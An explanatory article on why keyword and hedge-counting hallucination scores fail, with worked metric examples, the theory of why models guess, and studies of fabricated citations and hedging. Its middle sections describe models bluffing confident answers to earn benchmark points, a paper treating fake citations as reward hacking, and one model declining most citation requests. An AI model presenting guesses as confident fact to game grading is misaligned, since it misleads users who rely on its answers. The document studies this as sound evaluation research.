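# Why keyword-pattern hallucination scores fail, and how well the alternatives work

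## What is a keyword hallucination score?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Some of what they write is false or unsupported, and researchers call such statements hallucinations. Nobody can check millions of answers by hand, so developers look for automatic ways to estimate how often a model hallucinates. One of the simplest is the keyword hallucination score. A program searches each answer for chosen words, phrases or patterns and counts the matches, and its users treat the count as a measure of how often the model hallucinates.

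### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

The term "hallucination" is older than ChatGPT. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2019 research on machine translation, where it meant a translation that had little to do with the source sentence. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) dates it to 2017 and to systems that turn data into prose. By 2020 researchers also used it for details in a summary that were missing from the original article, even if the details were true. Later models answered questions without a source text, and the word came to cover fluent but false statements about the world.

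Anyone who measures hallucination therefore has to choose between factuality, which is agreement with the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with a supplied source text. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. That reply is factual but unfaithful to the passage. Conversely, a model that copies a misprinted date from an encyclopedia article the user supplied is faithful to the article but factually wrong.

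Some researchers use different standards for different tasks. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a test set of 10,923 prompts in nine areas, checks summaries against the original text and biographies against outside knowledge. A definition of hallucination that covers both standards is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by its source.

Liu and colleagues give a narrower, formal definition. They split an answer into claims. Each claim is the smallest statement that can be checked as true or false by itself. They then choose a reference, which may be a document, a database or the known facts of the world, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. They label each claim true, false or unknown against that reference, and the answer counts as a hallucination if any claim is false. They label a claim unknown if the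 reference neither confirms nor refutes it, and don't count it as a hallucination, whereas Ravichander and colleagues do count an unsupported claim in a summary as one.

The words "presents as fact" are important for keyword scores. Norman and colleagues restrict hallucination to statements made "without qualifying language", and the labelling rules of *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, classify a cautious answer as "no hallucination". Under either rule, a model that writes "possibly 1913" has arguably not hallucinated, even if the date is wrong.

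### What the scores count

Some keyword scores can be computed from the answer alone. Most of these count hedges (expressions of uncertainty such as "probably" or "I think"), on the assumption that doubtful wording accompanies weak knowledge. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Sanogo and Ardiccioni, 2025) applies this method to models that describe images. It divides the number of hedge words by the number of tokens (the pieces of words that a model handles) and gives the result a weight of 0.20 in a combined uncertainty score. The other three measures in the score come from the model's internals or from repeated answers. A total above 0.3 triggers a second look at the image. Two hedges in a ten-token answer would add 0.04 to the total. Sanogo and Ardiccioni chose the weights on theoretical grounds and advise testing them.

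There is no standard list of hedges. The list in *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) includes "I think" and "probably", but also "approximately", "often" and "typically", and every occurrence adds to the count. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has a shorter list of twelve entries, including "might", "perhaps" and "probably" but not "I think". It matches only whole words, so "maybe" is not also counted as "may", and it ignores a match if a negation such as "not" or "never" appears in the three words before it. These lists come from studies of abductive reasoning and moral judgment, not hallucination, but anyone designing a hedge counter has to make the same choices, and two reasonable designers can get different counts from the same answer.

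Keyword scores may not even agree on whether a phrase should raise or lower the score. Mattbusel's *LLM Hallucination Detector*, a developer's toolkit, lists both hedges ("I think", "perhaps") and confident words ("definitely", "guaranteed") as warning signs. Dates, percentages and sums of money also raise the score. Yet in one of its worked examples, a heavily hedged answer about the Eiffel Tower gets a lower hallucination probability because its uncertainty is "appropriate".

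Researchers use refusal phrases to identify abstentions, which are replies that decline to answer or ask for clarification. Ravichander and colleagues use a list of about two dozen, including "I'm sorry", "I don't" and "Unfortunately,". Some of their prompts ask about things that never happened, such as a famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, whose lives did not overlap. For these prompts, they count a failure to abstain as a hallucination, so the phrase list directly affects the score. A reply that opened "Unfortunately, the two men quarrelled" would count as an abstention even though it treats the meeting as real. Genuine abstentions can also contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports false information in 17.2% of 64 abstaining replies.

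Other keyword scores match the words of an answer against a reference. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) has perhaps the plainest formula:

score = 1 − (distinct words of the text that also occur in the source ÷ distinct words of the text)

A text whose words all appear in the source scores 0, and a text that shares no words with it scores 1. The formula makes sense only if the two are in the same language and worded very similarly. ROUGE, which counts words and word sequences shared with a reference summary, and CHAIR, which checks the objects named in an image caption against a list of what the image contains, work on a similar principle. *Navigating Hallucinations for Reasoning of Unintentional Activities* (2024) takes the reverse approach, treating reference keywords missing from the answer as a possible sign of hallucination, with the caveat that the model may have used synonyms.

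The developer Ritika combines four checks of this sort in the post *I Got 96% Recall on LLM Hallucination Detection With No ML Model*. An answer gets one point each for being long relative to the source text, using many words that aren't in the source, repeating many words from the question, and containing numbers that aren't in the source.

### Why people use them

People usually use keyword scores because they are cheap. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists the strengths of string matching and other code-based checks as being fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. It also describes them as lacking in nuance, and brittle when a valid answer doesn't match the expected pattern. Ritika wanted to avoid adding one black box to another, and to avoid methods that sample several answers to each question, which become expensive at thousands of answers a day.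 With a word count, a reader can see which words caused the flag.

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, give similar reasons for TRACT, their score for reasoning traces (the steps a model writes before its final answer). One of its eleven features is the trend in hedging. The score rises if hedge words become more frequent as the trace goes on. TRACT doesn't need a second model or access to the first model's internals, so it works on commercial systems that return only text. However, it compares several traces per question, ten in their experiments, and generating them costs money.

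Having many responses to grade can push researchers towards fixed rules, even after they have read some by hand. Two papers on image models study whether the tone of a request makes a model invent details that the picture does not show. In *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the researchers first inspected responses manually, then turned their criteria into a rule with a whitelist and applied it to 36,000 responses, 4,000 from each of nine models. *Tone Matters* (2026) uses human labels instead, arguing that hallucinations often depend too much on context for fixed keyword rules to capture.

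### Five answers about Marie Curie

The five answers below respond to the question "Which Nobel Prizes did Marie Curie win?" She won the physics prize in 1903, with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, and the chemistry prize in 1911, alone. Each answer is listed with its number of hedges and its word-overlap score from the formula above. For the overlap score, answer A is also the reference answer, the stored correct answer that a program compares with a response.

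| | Answer | True? | Hedges | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911. | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| B | I think physics in 1903 and probably chemistry in 1911. | Yes | 2 | 0.33 |
| C | Physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1913. | No | 0 | 0.17 |
| D | One, in 1908, for her treatise "The Inner Light of Minerals". | No | 0 | 0.91 |
| E | Physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911, the second jointly. | No | 0 | 0.33 |

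Answer C contains a subtle error, which is a small false detail (here a date) in an otherwise sound statement. Answer D is a plausible confabulation. The treatise does not exist, and its title was made up for this example, but it fits the topic and style of a true answer. Answer E is a partial hallucination because it mixes true claims with a false one.

A hedge counter that flags every answer with at least one hedge flags only B, which is correct. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, here 0 out of 1. Recall is the share of false answers that the counter flags, here 0 out of 3. The false positive rate is the share of true answers that it flags, here 1 out of 2.

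None of these numbers is enough on its own to judge a detector. A program that flagged all five answers would have a recall of 1, but a precision of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 1. Changing the threshold can improve one measure while worsening another. Ritika reports a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.96 when a flag requires one point, and a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.38 when it requires three. These are the developer's own figures, from 10,000 examples in the public dataset HaluEval, and the thresholds of the four checks were tuned to the same dataset.

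AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a score without setting a threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen false answer above a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The Curie answers give six pairs of one false answer (C, D or E) and one true answer (A or B). The hedge score ties each false answer with A and ranks each below B, so its AUROC is 1.5 out of 6, or 0.25, which is below chance. The word-overlap score gets 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. This overstates how well it works, because A is the reference answer and so matches itself perfectly. Even so, the score ranks C, which has the wrong date, below B, which has harmless hedges.

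Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose the hedge counter and a person who knows the facts rate the same five answers. They agree only on A, so observed agreement is 20%. The counter labels one answer false and the person labels three false. Two raters who applied labels at random at those rates would agree 44% of the time, so kappa is about −0.43. The correction for chance matters most when one label is much more common than the other. If 90% of the claims in a sample are true, a program that labels every claim true agrees with a human checker 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Ravichander and colleagues report 83% to 92% agreement between people and three of their automatic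 checkers, without correcting for chance.

The five answers are made up to show how the arithmetic works, so they aren't evidence of how often real models produce a B or a C.

### The count and what it stands for

A keyword score is a proxy. People measure it because it is easy to obtain and they expect it to correlate with hallucination. The hedge counter flags B every time it is run on the Curie answers, so its result is perfectly repeatable, but it measures hedging, not hallucination. Norman and colleagues require a hallucination benchmark to be repeatable, be open and involve subject experts, and they stress that none of the three is sufficient by itself.

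For *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), three reviewers sorted 536 terms by whether they make a statement more certain, less certain or neither. Their agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement for more than two raters) of 0.72. People largely agree on how a word like "maybe" changes a statement's certainty, but their agreement is not evidence that the statement is correct.

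Judging by Ritika's figures, the keyword score probably does well largely by separating long answers from short ones, rather than detecting false ones. In the HaluEval examples, false answers averaged 22% of the length of the source text, and true ones averaged 5%. False answers repeated 39% of the question's words on average, compared with 2% for true ones. The post's example of a correct answer is just "2006." A correct reply that began "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics" would repeat three of the question's seven words, or 43%, which is over the 20% limit and enough to get it flagged.

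One test for this kind of confusion is to change something that should not affect the score and see whether the score changes. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested detectors meant to judge a model's reasoning by replacing the final answer in each trace with the correct one and leaving the reasoning unchanged. Several detectors' ability to separate good traces from bad changed markedly, so part of their apparent skill had come from the final answer.

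A change in a product's house style can also change a hedge counter's score. Norman and colleagues recall that ChatGPT, in its 3.5 versions, for a time advised users who asked about elections to confirm the details with their local election agency. Users of the later GPT-4o no longer saw this caution in April 2025. A counter with such cautions on its list would have recorded fewer hallucinations after the change, even if the model had given all the same voting dates.

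## Why can a false answer read like a true one?

The facts in an answer can change without changing its keyword score, and vice versa. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is true and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is false. Both sentences have the same form and neither contains a hedge, so a reader who doesn't know the two people can't tell which is false, even by counting words.

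### The matched-pair argument

Suppose a score depends only on how often certain patterns occur in an answer. A true answer and a false answer that contain those patterns equally often will then get the same score, so any threshold will flag both or neither.

The same holds for a large set of such pairs. Scores may differ between pairs, but each score is as common among the false answers as among the true ones. A randomly chosen false answer is therefore as likely to score above a randomly chosen true one as below it, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. For example, suppose both answers score 0 in one pair and 2 in another. Of the four ways to compare a false answer with a true one, two are ties, worth half a point each. The false answer scores higher in one of the others, which earns one point, and lower in the last, which earns none, for a total of 2 points out of 4. At any threshold, recall equals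 the false positive rate, and half of the flagged answers are true.

A longer word list helps only if the added words are more common in false answers than in true ones. Even then, wording alone can't show whether an answer is true, because truth also depends on the world. "Marie Curie has won one Nobel Prize" was true in 1910 and false in 1912. The surrounding text matters too. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter describes a basketball report that gives one player's points for the Grizzlies and adds that Isaiah Thomas scored 15. Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter counts the sentence as a hallucination because most readers will come away believing something false.

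### Six kinds of subtle error

Subtle errors produce close matches, because the false sentence differs from the true one by a word or two.

| Kind of error | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "DEEPSEEK" contains 1 D. | "DEEPSEEK" contains 2 Ds. |
| Date | Adam Kalai finished his dissertation in 2001. | Adam Kalai finished his dissertation in 2002. |
| Entity | Kalai wrote it at Carnegie Mellon. | Kalai wrote it at Harvard. |
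| Negation | Antibiotics do not kill viruses. | Antibiotics do kill viruses. |
| Attribution | Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*. | Huxley wrote *On the Origin of Species*. |
| Overgeneralisation | Everyone with type 1 diabetes needs insulin. | Everyone with diabetes needs insulin. |

The first three errors come from model answers that Kalai and colleagues recorded, and the other three are made up. A hedge counter scores all twelve sentences 0. A counter that flags dates gives 2001 and 2002 the same score.

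A hedge counter can give a true sentence a higher hallucination score than a false overgeneralisation. "Swans are typically white" is true and "Swans are always white" is false, but the hedge list in *CEDAR-GRPO* includes "typically", so the true sentence scores higher.

The size of a change in wording is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Reiter notes that falsely stating that the patient was vomiting is a serious error in a summary of a medical consultation. The same mistake about the patient's wife probably wouldn't affect the patient's care. People can also disagree about whether there is an error at all. Readers disagreed about whether a basketball team's "frontcourt" did most of the damage, as one report said, because some took the word to mean two players and others three.

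### Where the argument stops

The matched-pair argument applies only when the counted patterns match between the true and false answers. In practice, false answers may differ from true ones on average, and a score can use the difference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 18% of fabricated citations contained a hyperlink, compared with 5% of real ones. Flagging every citation with a hyperlink would give an AUROC of 0.565, which is better than chance, but would miss 82% of the fabrications. Length can also carry some signal, as it did in the HaluEval answers.

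Sometimes the text alone reveals an error. If a medical summary reports both no family history of bowel issues and a father with colon cancer, one of the statements must be false. But finding the conflict requires comparing what the statements mean, which counting keywords doesn't do.

A word count does measure some faults well. Kalai and colleagues mention models that open too many replies with "Certainly". The wording itself is the fault there, so a single test for the word is enough.

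### How a model comes to guess

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every statement in the collection is true. The model learns spelling and grammar because their patterns recur constantly, but no pattern reveals a birthday that is missing from the text, and any of 365 dates would read equally fluently. The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

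The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random picks from all the plausible falsehoods. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. A statement passes as valid if the model's probability of producing it is greater than 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

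error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ E) − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The factor of 2 arises in two ways:

- A false statement that passes makes up 1/(2E) of the test. The model produces it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much.
- If the true statements that fail make up a share q of the training text, they make up q/2 of the test. A well-calibrated model also devotes about q of its own output to low-probability statements. Few of these can be true, because there are few valid statements and each has a low probability, so nearly all of that output is false.

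δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the two shares that the second case treats as equal. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

For facts without a pattern, the bound depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Kalai and Santosh Vempala derived an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The idea builds on an estimate by Alan Turing: the share of observations that occur only once indicates how likely the next observation is to be something new. For birthdays, with N training examples, the 2025 version is

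error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound comes to about 19% minus δ. The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random, and it holds with at least 99% probability. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to 0 and the bound predicts no errors, which fits how rarely models get them wrong.

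This account helps explain why word lists do badly. If certain wording distinguished true statements from false ones in the training text, a model could learn that pattern, just as it learns spelling. The errors that remain after pretraining tend to be ones that no such pattern distinguishes from true statements.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce its errors. But most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. This grading also favours answers that look well informed. A student who is bluffing writes "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn", because the vaguer answer is unlikely to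 earn the point. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reward models, which score answers during training, can favour confidence and fluency over accuracy.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same four researchers tested the effect of grading. They put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models, with and without a safeguard that made the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Under scoring that deducted one point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised the same model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. The experiment shows that grading by accuracy penalises caution, but it doesn't show how much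 of a model's guessing comes from training under such grading.

### Objections to this account

Vempala, in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls the original work "entirely theoretical". *Innovation* (2026) notes that researchers can estimate two of its central quantities, miscalibration and the probability of unseen facts, only indirectly. Follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns, cited by Kalai and colleagues, provide some empirical support by largely confirming the relationship between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

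Separating the causes of false answers is harder. A model may invent an answer because it cannot retrieve the fact, or because its training rewarded it for answering rather than abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. It proposes comparing the model's replies to questions about obscure but real items with its replies to questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but an honest reply would be different for each.

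*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the emphasis on incentives. To abstain at the right moment, a model must represent facts and detect when one is missing, and the paper argues that the incentive account assumes this ability. Liu and colleagues accept that abstention helps, but argue that the model still fails the task because its picture of the world is incomplete.

Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is avoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. That works as a counterexample, but such a program would be far less useful than a chatbot.

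I think false answers are about as hard to detect with a keyword score whichever cause dominates, because a model that cannot retrieve a date and a model that has learned not to abstain can both write the same confident sentence with the same wrong date.

### Fabricated references

The singleton argument doesn't explain invented references well. Researchers publicise their papers, so a title usually appears on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cause is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

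A fabricated reference is perhaps the clearest example of a plausible confabulation. It has authors, a title, a journal and a year in the usual order, and parts of it may be real. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an early study of ChatGPT in which invented citations often combined real authors' names with made-up titles. Checking that the author exists would not expose such a fake, so someone has to look up the whole reference.

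Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and removed one reference from each. The removed reference was a known fabrication in 50 passages and real in the other 19. They asked 26 models without web search, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply the complete reference, including a PubMed identifier or DOI (standard codes for looking up a paper).

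A program searched four bibliographic indexes for every title in the 24,518 responses, and people reviewed each close match. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no indexed paper, which was the case in 55.4% of the responses. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, 12.0% named a real paper without one, and in the remaining 1.7% the model declined. For the five models released in 2026, the fabrication rate was 35.3%.

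Fabrication rates varied widely between models. Ministral 3B, a small model, fabricated 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. When a passage had originally contained a fake reference, the models mostly invented a different one, so a list of known fabrications would have caught few of the new ones.

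Many of the references to real papers contained subtle errors. Where the paper existed and the identifier worked, the journal was correct in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was right and the model had invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of these and Sonnet in only 28.7%. Across all models, 14.9% of responses were correct in every field that Topaz and colleagues checked.

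These rates don't apply to every use. The prompts required complete references, and a model with a search tool might do better. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found a much lower fabrication rate, 7.13% of 2,736 references, when graders asked about orthopaedic guidelines, but only 49.34% of those references were free of errors.

A lookup would count a real paper as fabricated if none of the four indexes listed it, although Topaz and colleagues did recover 548 works from outside biomedicine. They didn't check whether the real papers supported the passages that cited them, which would require someone with the relevant expertise to read the papers.

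## Do hedges and refusal phrases show which answers are wrong?

A false answer can match a true one word for word except for the date. A hedge counter would still be useful if models usually hedged when they were wrong but not when they were right. Testing this requires marking a set of answers as right or wrong, marking the hedges separately, and comparing the two.

### Hedges in 1,169 answers

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) did this with 142 factual questions and five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. They asked each question twice, once in full and once without its subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?", with the same reference answer. A model that answers the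 short version has to guess the missing subject, so comparing the two answers shows whether models signal that they are guessing.

Two of the researchers labelled each reply correct, incorrect or abstained, and coded its wording as hedged, qualified or assertive. Hedged replies used phrases such as "I think" and "might". Qualified replies used weaker hedges such as "likely" and "generally", or were plain statements. Assertive replies used words such as "definitely". The prompt didn't ask the models how confident they were, so the hedges are the ones an ordinary user would see.

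Leaving out abstentions, the models gave 1,169 answers, of which about 44% were wrong. The percentages in the paper imply these counts:

| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 128 | 390 | 518 |
| Right | 72 | 579 | 651 |

Hedging carries some information, since the models hedged about twice as often when they were wrong. But a detector that flags every hedged answer would catch only 24.7% of the wrong answers (its recall), and 40.2% of the answers it didn't flag would be wrong. Its false positive rate would be 11.1% and its precision 64.0%.

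For a detector that only says yes or no, the AUROC follows from two of these numbers:

AUROC = (1 + recall − false positive rate) ÷ 2

This gives 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 for their three-level code, so separating the assertive answers from the rest didn't help.

The precision looks better than the AUROC because the questions were hard. If the model were wrong only 10% of the time, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would flag about 25 of the 100 wrong answers in a set of 1,000, and about 100 of the 900 right ones. Its precision would be about 20%, so four out of five flagged answers would be correct.

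Recall also varied between models. The detector would catch 39.2% of Gemma 4 31B's errors but 17.5% of Nemotron 3 Super's, although the two models had similar error rates on the full questions (38.6% and 40.7%). Someone comparing them by counting hedges could easily mistake a difference in style for a difference in accuracy.

Removing the subject from the questions raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. The share of wrong answers with a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the share of right answers with a hedge doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. The models hedged a little more often overall, but their hedges were no better at separating wrong answers from lucky guesses. By the formula above, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.57 on the full questions to 0.55 on the shortened ones. The models stated which subject they had assumed,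 or noted that something was missing, in only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions.

These figures should be read as approximate, for several reasons. The raters' agreement on hedging was poor at first (kappa 0.498), and they agreed completely (kappa 1) only after rereading the definitions and coding the wording again. Their initial disagreement suggests that other people might draw the line elsewhere. A longer word list that included "likely" would flag more answers, both right and wrong. The system prompt asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, so some of the errors were unavoidable. The study also covers no proprietary models.

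### When the definition excuses a cautious error

The calculation above counts a hedged wrong answer as an error that a detector should catch, but some annotation rules differ. *HalluScore* exempts cautious answers, so it classifies a hedged wrong answer as an error but not a hallucination.

Under that rule, the 128 hedged wrong answers from Sadi and colleagues no longer count as hallucinations, which leaves the 390 unhedged ones. The detector flags the same 200 answers, but none of them is now a hallucination. Its precision and recall are both 0, its false positive rate is 25.7% (200 of 779), and its AUROC drops from 0.57, slightly better than chance, to 0.37, worse than chance. The hallucination rate also falls from 44% to 33%, even though the models' answers haven't changed.

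Reversing the score so that hedges lower it would give an AUROC of 0.63, but this result would be circular because the definition already excludes hedged answers from hallucinations. The score would partly detect that exclusion, and a reader who relied on it could still believe a wrong date.

The rules also distinguish between phrases that a word list might group together because they all avoid committing to a claim. Annotators for *HalluScore* label "I don't know" as no hallucination, but they label answers with "many think" or "many people believe" as factual hallucinations. The difference may reflect the questions, many of which concern myths and misconceptions. "Many people believe that vampires avoid garlic" is true, but it is a poor answer to someone who asks when to beware of vampires.

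These differences matter to anyone who trains or tests a detector on combined datasets. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams built hallucination detectors for Arabic answers. Two of its four subtasks used a training set of 4,705 answers that combined HalluScore with another dataset, HalluTruthQA. HalluTruthQA labels an answer hallucinated if it contains at least one incorrect, fabricated or unsupported claim, and its published rules include no exception for cautious wording. An answer such as "perhaps 1913" could therefore have one label in HalluScore and the opposite label in HalluTruthQA.

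The winning system in the subtask on unseen questions had an AUROC of 0.94 on the development data, which mixed both datasets, and 0.77 on the test data, which came only from HalluScore. Alansari and colleagues attribute the drop to HalluScore's harder questions. The mismatch in labelling rules may also have contributed, and the published scores don't separate the two causes.

The annotators of HalluScore's answers agreed closely on how to apply the rule (kappa was at least 0.94 for every model), but a user of the dataset still has to decide whether the rule fits the purpose. If the aim is to protect readers from wrong dates, a hedged wrong date should count. Excusing the hedge makes sense for testing whether a model overstates what it knows, but then a hedge count can't also serve as a warning sign.

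### Hedges and the model's own confidence

Hedges might reflect a model's confidence well even if they are a poor guide to whether its answers are true. A model might also use hedges in its own way, for example writing "perhaps" when it is fairly sure and "I think" when it is guessing. A developer who knew this could weight each phrase separately.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They first estimated how confident a model was in each sentence it wrote. They asked the same question several more times, and another language model judged how many of the new responses contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, the confidence was 0.8. They then averaged these values for each hedge:

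confidence of a hedge = sum of the confidences of the sentences containing it ÷ number of those sentences

If "I think" appeared in two sentences with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, its value would be 0.7. Sentences without a hedge formed their own category. The researchers calculated a separate value for each model and dataset, then checked whether the values stayed the same.

The values were fairly stable within a dataset. When Liu and Cohan used values from one part of a dataset to predict the model's confidence in another part, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across datasets, it was between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 within a dataset to 0.26 across datasets. Weights fitted to trivia questions might therefore work badly on medical ones.

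Different hedges also had similar confidence values. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these values was typically only 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model, even though the confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. So whether a model wrote "I think" or "it is likely" revealed little about how sure it was. For all 13 models, the same hedge tended to go with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, although the link was weak for some models.

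Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. With unhedged sentences included, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B, where 1 means the same order every time. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. The correlation barely changed for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

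This fits the results on the factual questions, where the presence of a hedge was a weak signal. Fine distinctions between hedges seem to add little, so a more elaborate system of weights probably wouldn't improve a hedge counter much. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because Liu and Cohan told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, while Sadi and colleagues gave no such instruction. Even a perfect match between hedges and confidence wouldn't expose every error, because a model that repeats the same false date in every sample has a confidence of 1 by this measure.

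### Hedging across ten reasoning traces

A reasoning trace gives a hedge counter more text to search than a one-line answer does. TRACT, a score Zollicoffer and colleagues designed for these traces, uses the position of the hedges instead of their total. It divides each trace into steps and counts how many words in each step are on a fixed list, which includes "however", "although", "maybe", "perhaps", "might", "could", "seems" and "hmm". It then fits a straight line to the counts and takes the line's slope.

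For example, a trace with 0, 0, 1 and 3 hedges in its four steps has a slope of 4 if position in the trace runs from 0 to 1, which raises the hallucination score. A trace with 3, 1, 0 and 0 hedges has a slope of −4, which lowers it. A simple count would treat the two alike because both contain four hedges. But the model seems to become less sure of its approach in the first trace, while in the second it starts out unsure and then settles on one.

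The slope is one of eleven features, which form three groups:

| Group | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | More question marks; more words per step; more steps that are no longer than the one before | |
| Structure | Growing use of hedges; a high step count in the longest trace; increasingly irregular step lengths | More steps with a colon; a longer longest step |
| Content | Different vocabulary in the middle of the traces; different vocabulary at the end; the same capitalised words in consecutive steps | |

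For the two vocabulary features, TRACT compares every pair of traces, which makes 45 pairs for ten traces. The difference between two steps is

difference = 1 − (distinct words in both steps ÷ distinct words in either step)

If one trace ends with "so Alice has the ball" and another with "so Bob has the ball", they share four of their six distinct words, so the difference is 0.33. The program rescales each feature and limits it to the range from −3 to 3 so that one odd trace can't dominate. The structure group always counts in full. The other two groups count less when steps average close to 28 words, and not at all at exactly 28, because the designers found these cues less reliable in flowing prose. For example, a question mark may signal confusion in terse notes but careful explanation in a paragraph.

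Zollicoffer and colleagues tested TRACT on five models and four sets of problems. They also used two checks to test whether a detector depends on the final answer. FORCE replaces the final answer in every trace with the correct one, in a uniform format. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer. Neither check changes the rest of the reasoning, and each response keeps its original label as correct or incorrect. A detector that relies on the reasoning should therefore perform about equally well under both.

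The table shows TRACT's AUROC, averaged over the five models from the published results. The range covers single models under either check.

| Problems | Original traces | FORCE | REMOVE | Range under the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH-Tracking (following swapped objects) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.45–0.84 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.57–0.79 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63–0.81 |
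| CausalT5K (claims about cause and effect) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.56–0.75 |

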